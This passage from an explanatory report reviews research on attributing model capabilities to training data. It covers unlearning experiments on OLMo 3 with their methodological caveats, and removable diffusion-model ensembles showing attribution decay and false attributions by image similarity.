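In unlearning, researchers train a finished model to do worse on chosen documents, the forget set, while trying to preserve its performance on others, the retain set. This takes far less compute than pretraining, so they can use it to test attribution scores on fairly large models.

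Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, studied the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3, whose pretraining data contain about 1.26 billion distinct documents. They sampled 5.7 million of these documents from 576 categories, each pairing one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. They scored each document by how well its gradient aligned with the gradients of questions from four benchmarks. Because single-document scores were too noisy to interpret, they averaged the scores within each category.

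The highest-scoring category for SocialIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, was customer-support text about literature. That category had negative scores for the other three benchmarks, which cover science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. Their highest scores were in documentation and similar formats.

To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues took each topic in turn and made the model unlearn the 200 documents with the highest scores for a benchmark. In separate runs, it unlearned random documents from the same topic. With 24 topics and three seeds, this gave 72 comparisons per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the high-scoring documents than when it unlearned the random ones.

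| Benchmark | Median extra loss, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM (science knowledge) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only SocialIQA clearly supports the scores. Its p-value was about 0.00001 when Matlin and colleagues counted all 72 comparisons separately, but 0.02 when they averaged the three seeds for each topic. The second figure is more reliable because runs on the same topic are not independent tests of the scores. The researchers also report selective damage in two other open models, although which categories scored highly depended on the model and its data.

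The size of the random sets is unclear. According to the paper, they matched the targeted sets in size, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, lists 1,000 random documents against 200 targeted ones. Larger random sets would probably do more damage, which would make the SocialIQA result more impressive. But the comparison would not isolate the effect of which documents were chosen, because the sets would also differ in size.

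The scores were less useful for predicting how much damage unlearning would do. In a separate experiment with 2,000 documents per topic, unlearning documents from the whole corpus did about as much damage as unlearning a typical topic, or more. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from the unlearning process itself. High-scoring documents also did not always produce the most selective damage. In the topic with the highest score for SocialIQA, unlearning random documents did 11.6 times as much damage to SocialIQA as to the other benchmarks on average, compared with 8.6 times for the highest-scoring documents.

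#### Why unlearning differs from never training

The experiment used unlearning, which adds a new stage of training and leaves the old one in place. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), published by Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, nevertheless describes the experiment as a test of what would happen if the researchers deleted the data.

Unlearning documents can have a different effect from leaving them out of pretraining. The forget set contained 200 documents, about one in every 6 million of OLMo 3's pretraining documents. Leaving them out would almost certainly make no measurable difference to SocialIQA accuracy, because so many similar documents would remain. Unlearning them reduced accuracy because it also suppressed what they had in common with other documents. Similarly, unlearning A in the "either" game is more like removing both A and B than removing A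 alone.

Unlearning can also leave a model worse at predicting a document than if it had never trained on it. Matlin and colleagues set unlearning to stop once the model predicted the forget set as badly as the original model had predicted a shuffled version of it. (It also stopped after 5,000 steps, or if general knowledge fell too far.) A model that had never trained on a novel would still predict its sentences better than shuffled text, because it would have learned grammar and common phrases from other text.

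The test is also partly circular. The attribution score depends on how well a document's gradient aligns with the benchmark's, and unlearning moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on that document. For a small step, the benchmark's loss rises in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, which is closely related to the score. Unlearning a high-scoring document should therefore raise the benchmark's loss more, whatever part the document played in pretraining. The success on SocialIQA is thus weaker evidence about pretraining, and the weak or reversed results on the other three benchmarks are more surprising.

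Random controls also behave differently under unlearning, which can harm the whole model even when leaving the same few documents out of pretraining would do almost nothing. *OriginBlame* (2026) compared the effects of unlearning data it had traced to particular authors and random sets of the same size, in a 1.7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on questions and answers from Chinese Wikipedia. Afterward, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on the retained data was between 6.3 and 7.0 for the author sets and 7.4 or 7.5 for the random ones. This is probably because random documents resemble the rest of the data, so unlearning them damages performance on all of it. A similar effect might explain why random documents did more damage than high-scoring ones on ARC-Challenge.

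A failure to unlearn something is also hard to interpret. In work with an earlier OLMo model, described by Ai2, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach found that facts that appeared more often in pretraining were harder to erase, and that whether the same model seemed to have forgotten a fact could depend on the measure. *Provable unlearning in topic modeling and downstream tasks* (Wei, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) presents an unlearning method with mathematical guarantees, but for topic models, simple language models that ignore word order.

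A more convincing test would start with a model small enough to retrain. Researchers could make it unlearn each topic, then train new models without each topic, and compare how much each benchmark score falls. If both methods ranked the topics in the same order at several model sizes, unlearning would be better evidence about models too large to retrain.

### Models built for removal

A developer can also design a model so that removing data requires no retraining. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, did this with diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their ensemble contains several diffusion models, each trained separately on a different selection of the data, and averages their predictions of the finished image at every step.

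To remove a training image, they switch off every ensemble member that trained on it. They assign images to members so that this never removes any other image completely. For example, if an ensemble has four members and each image goes to two of them, there are six possible pairs, so six images can each have a different pair. Switching off members 1 and 2 completely removes only the image that went to both, because every other image also went to member 3 or 4. The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the ensemble. Twenty members, with ten for each image, would in principle be enough for 184,756 images.

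Dai and Gifford generated an image, then regenerated it with each part of the training data removed in turn, keeping the prompt and the random noise the same. An ensemble trained on the work of 744 artists, for example, gives 744 alternative images, each made without one artist's work. Dai and Gifford call the largest difference between the original and any alternative the counterfactual radius. A small radius means no single part of the data changed the image much.

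#### Attribution decay

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. They removed a single image in 16 of the ensembles, all the images of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. For all three kinds of removal, the radius was smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest. A power law in the size of the training set explained 85% of the variation in the average radius when they measured differences between pixels, and 59% when they measured differences in meaning. They call this decline attribution decay. It occurred even though a larger training set usually offers more removals to try, which should tend to make the largest difference bigger.

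Each image is also a smaller fraction of a larger training set, which could explain the decline on its own. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 groups and varied the number of images per group. Removing one group always removed about 1% of the data, but the radius still shrank as the total grew from 256 to 8,192 images. So a group's share of the data doesn't determine the effect of removing it, even within one collection. Attribution decay also persisted when they fixed the number of passes through the data and when they used text prompts.

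In an ensemble trained on digits in pure black and white, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever training image Dai and Gifford removed. Those 14 images still depended on the training data, because the ensemble could not have drawn a digit without any. Since the leave-one-out effects were all zero, the whole effect was interaction, as with the two identical documents. Dai and Gifford suggest that large collections contain the same useful features many times over, and that removing duplicates might make images easier to attribute.

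#### The check by full retraining

To check whether the ensemble design had caused the decline, they also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits. One was trained on 256 images, another on 1,024, and each of the other 1,280 on one of these sets with a single image left out. The radius was again significantly smaller with the larger training set. They repeated the check on pictures of clothing and got the same result.

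This is the best evidence that attribution decay also occurs in ordinary models, but it covers only small, simple images and a fourfold increase in data. All the evidence for the largest training sets comes from ensembles.

#### False attributions by similarity

A common way to attribute a generated image is to find the training image that looks most like it. Dai and Gifford tested this by removing the matched image, or all the work of the matched artist, and generating the image again. If the new version still looked most like the removed work, they counted the original attribution as false.

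Small changes can also alter the match by chance, so they calculated the false attribution rate as:

(share of matches that survive removing the matched part) / (share that survive removing a random other part)

If 45% of matches survive the first removal and 90% survive the second, the rate is 45/90, or 50%. This rate generally rose with the amount of training data. In one ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, a generated picture most resembled a painting that may be by Robert Campin, and removing all of Campin's work changed the picture substantially. In another ensemble trained on 50,000, a picture most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left it largely unchanged. A similarity score could still identify a painting that a buyer would recognise in the output, but it would not predict what the model would produce without that artist's work.

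#### Limits of the ensemble

In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, Gifford calls this the first exact method for deleting data efficiently on a large scale. It is exact in that the remaining ensemble members never trained on the removed data. But the method leaves fewer members, whereas retraining the ensemble without one image would keep them all. The radius therefore includes any change caused by losing members, which probably makes images look more attributable than they are.

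Averaging could have the opposite effect, because an average of many models may be less sensitive to one training image than a single model is. Ensembles trained on small data sets also produced blurrier images than ordinary models, while those trained on large data sets compared well with them, so some of the apparent decline in attributability might reflect how the ensemble's performance changes with the amount of data. The method works only if a developer builds the model this way from the start, so it can't show the effect of removing an artist's work from the training data of an existing commercial image generator.

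Dai and Gifford argue that attribution to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible for current commercial diffusion models, which may train on a billion images. Their claim extrapolates far beyond their largest experiment and describes typical outputs. However, they note that even models of that size produce near-copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million, and such a copy could well depend on one particular image.

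Their results also don't show what happens when larger groups are removed. Removing every landscape painter's work from the training data would probably change a generated landscape, even though removing one painter's work might not. Most attribution studies delete large sets of influential data, so a method can pass their tests without being able to identify any single image or artist whose removal would change the output.
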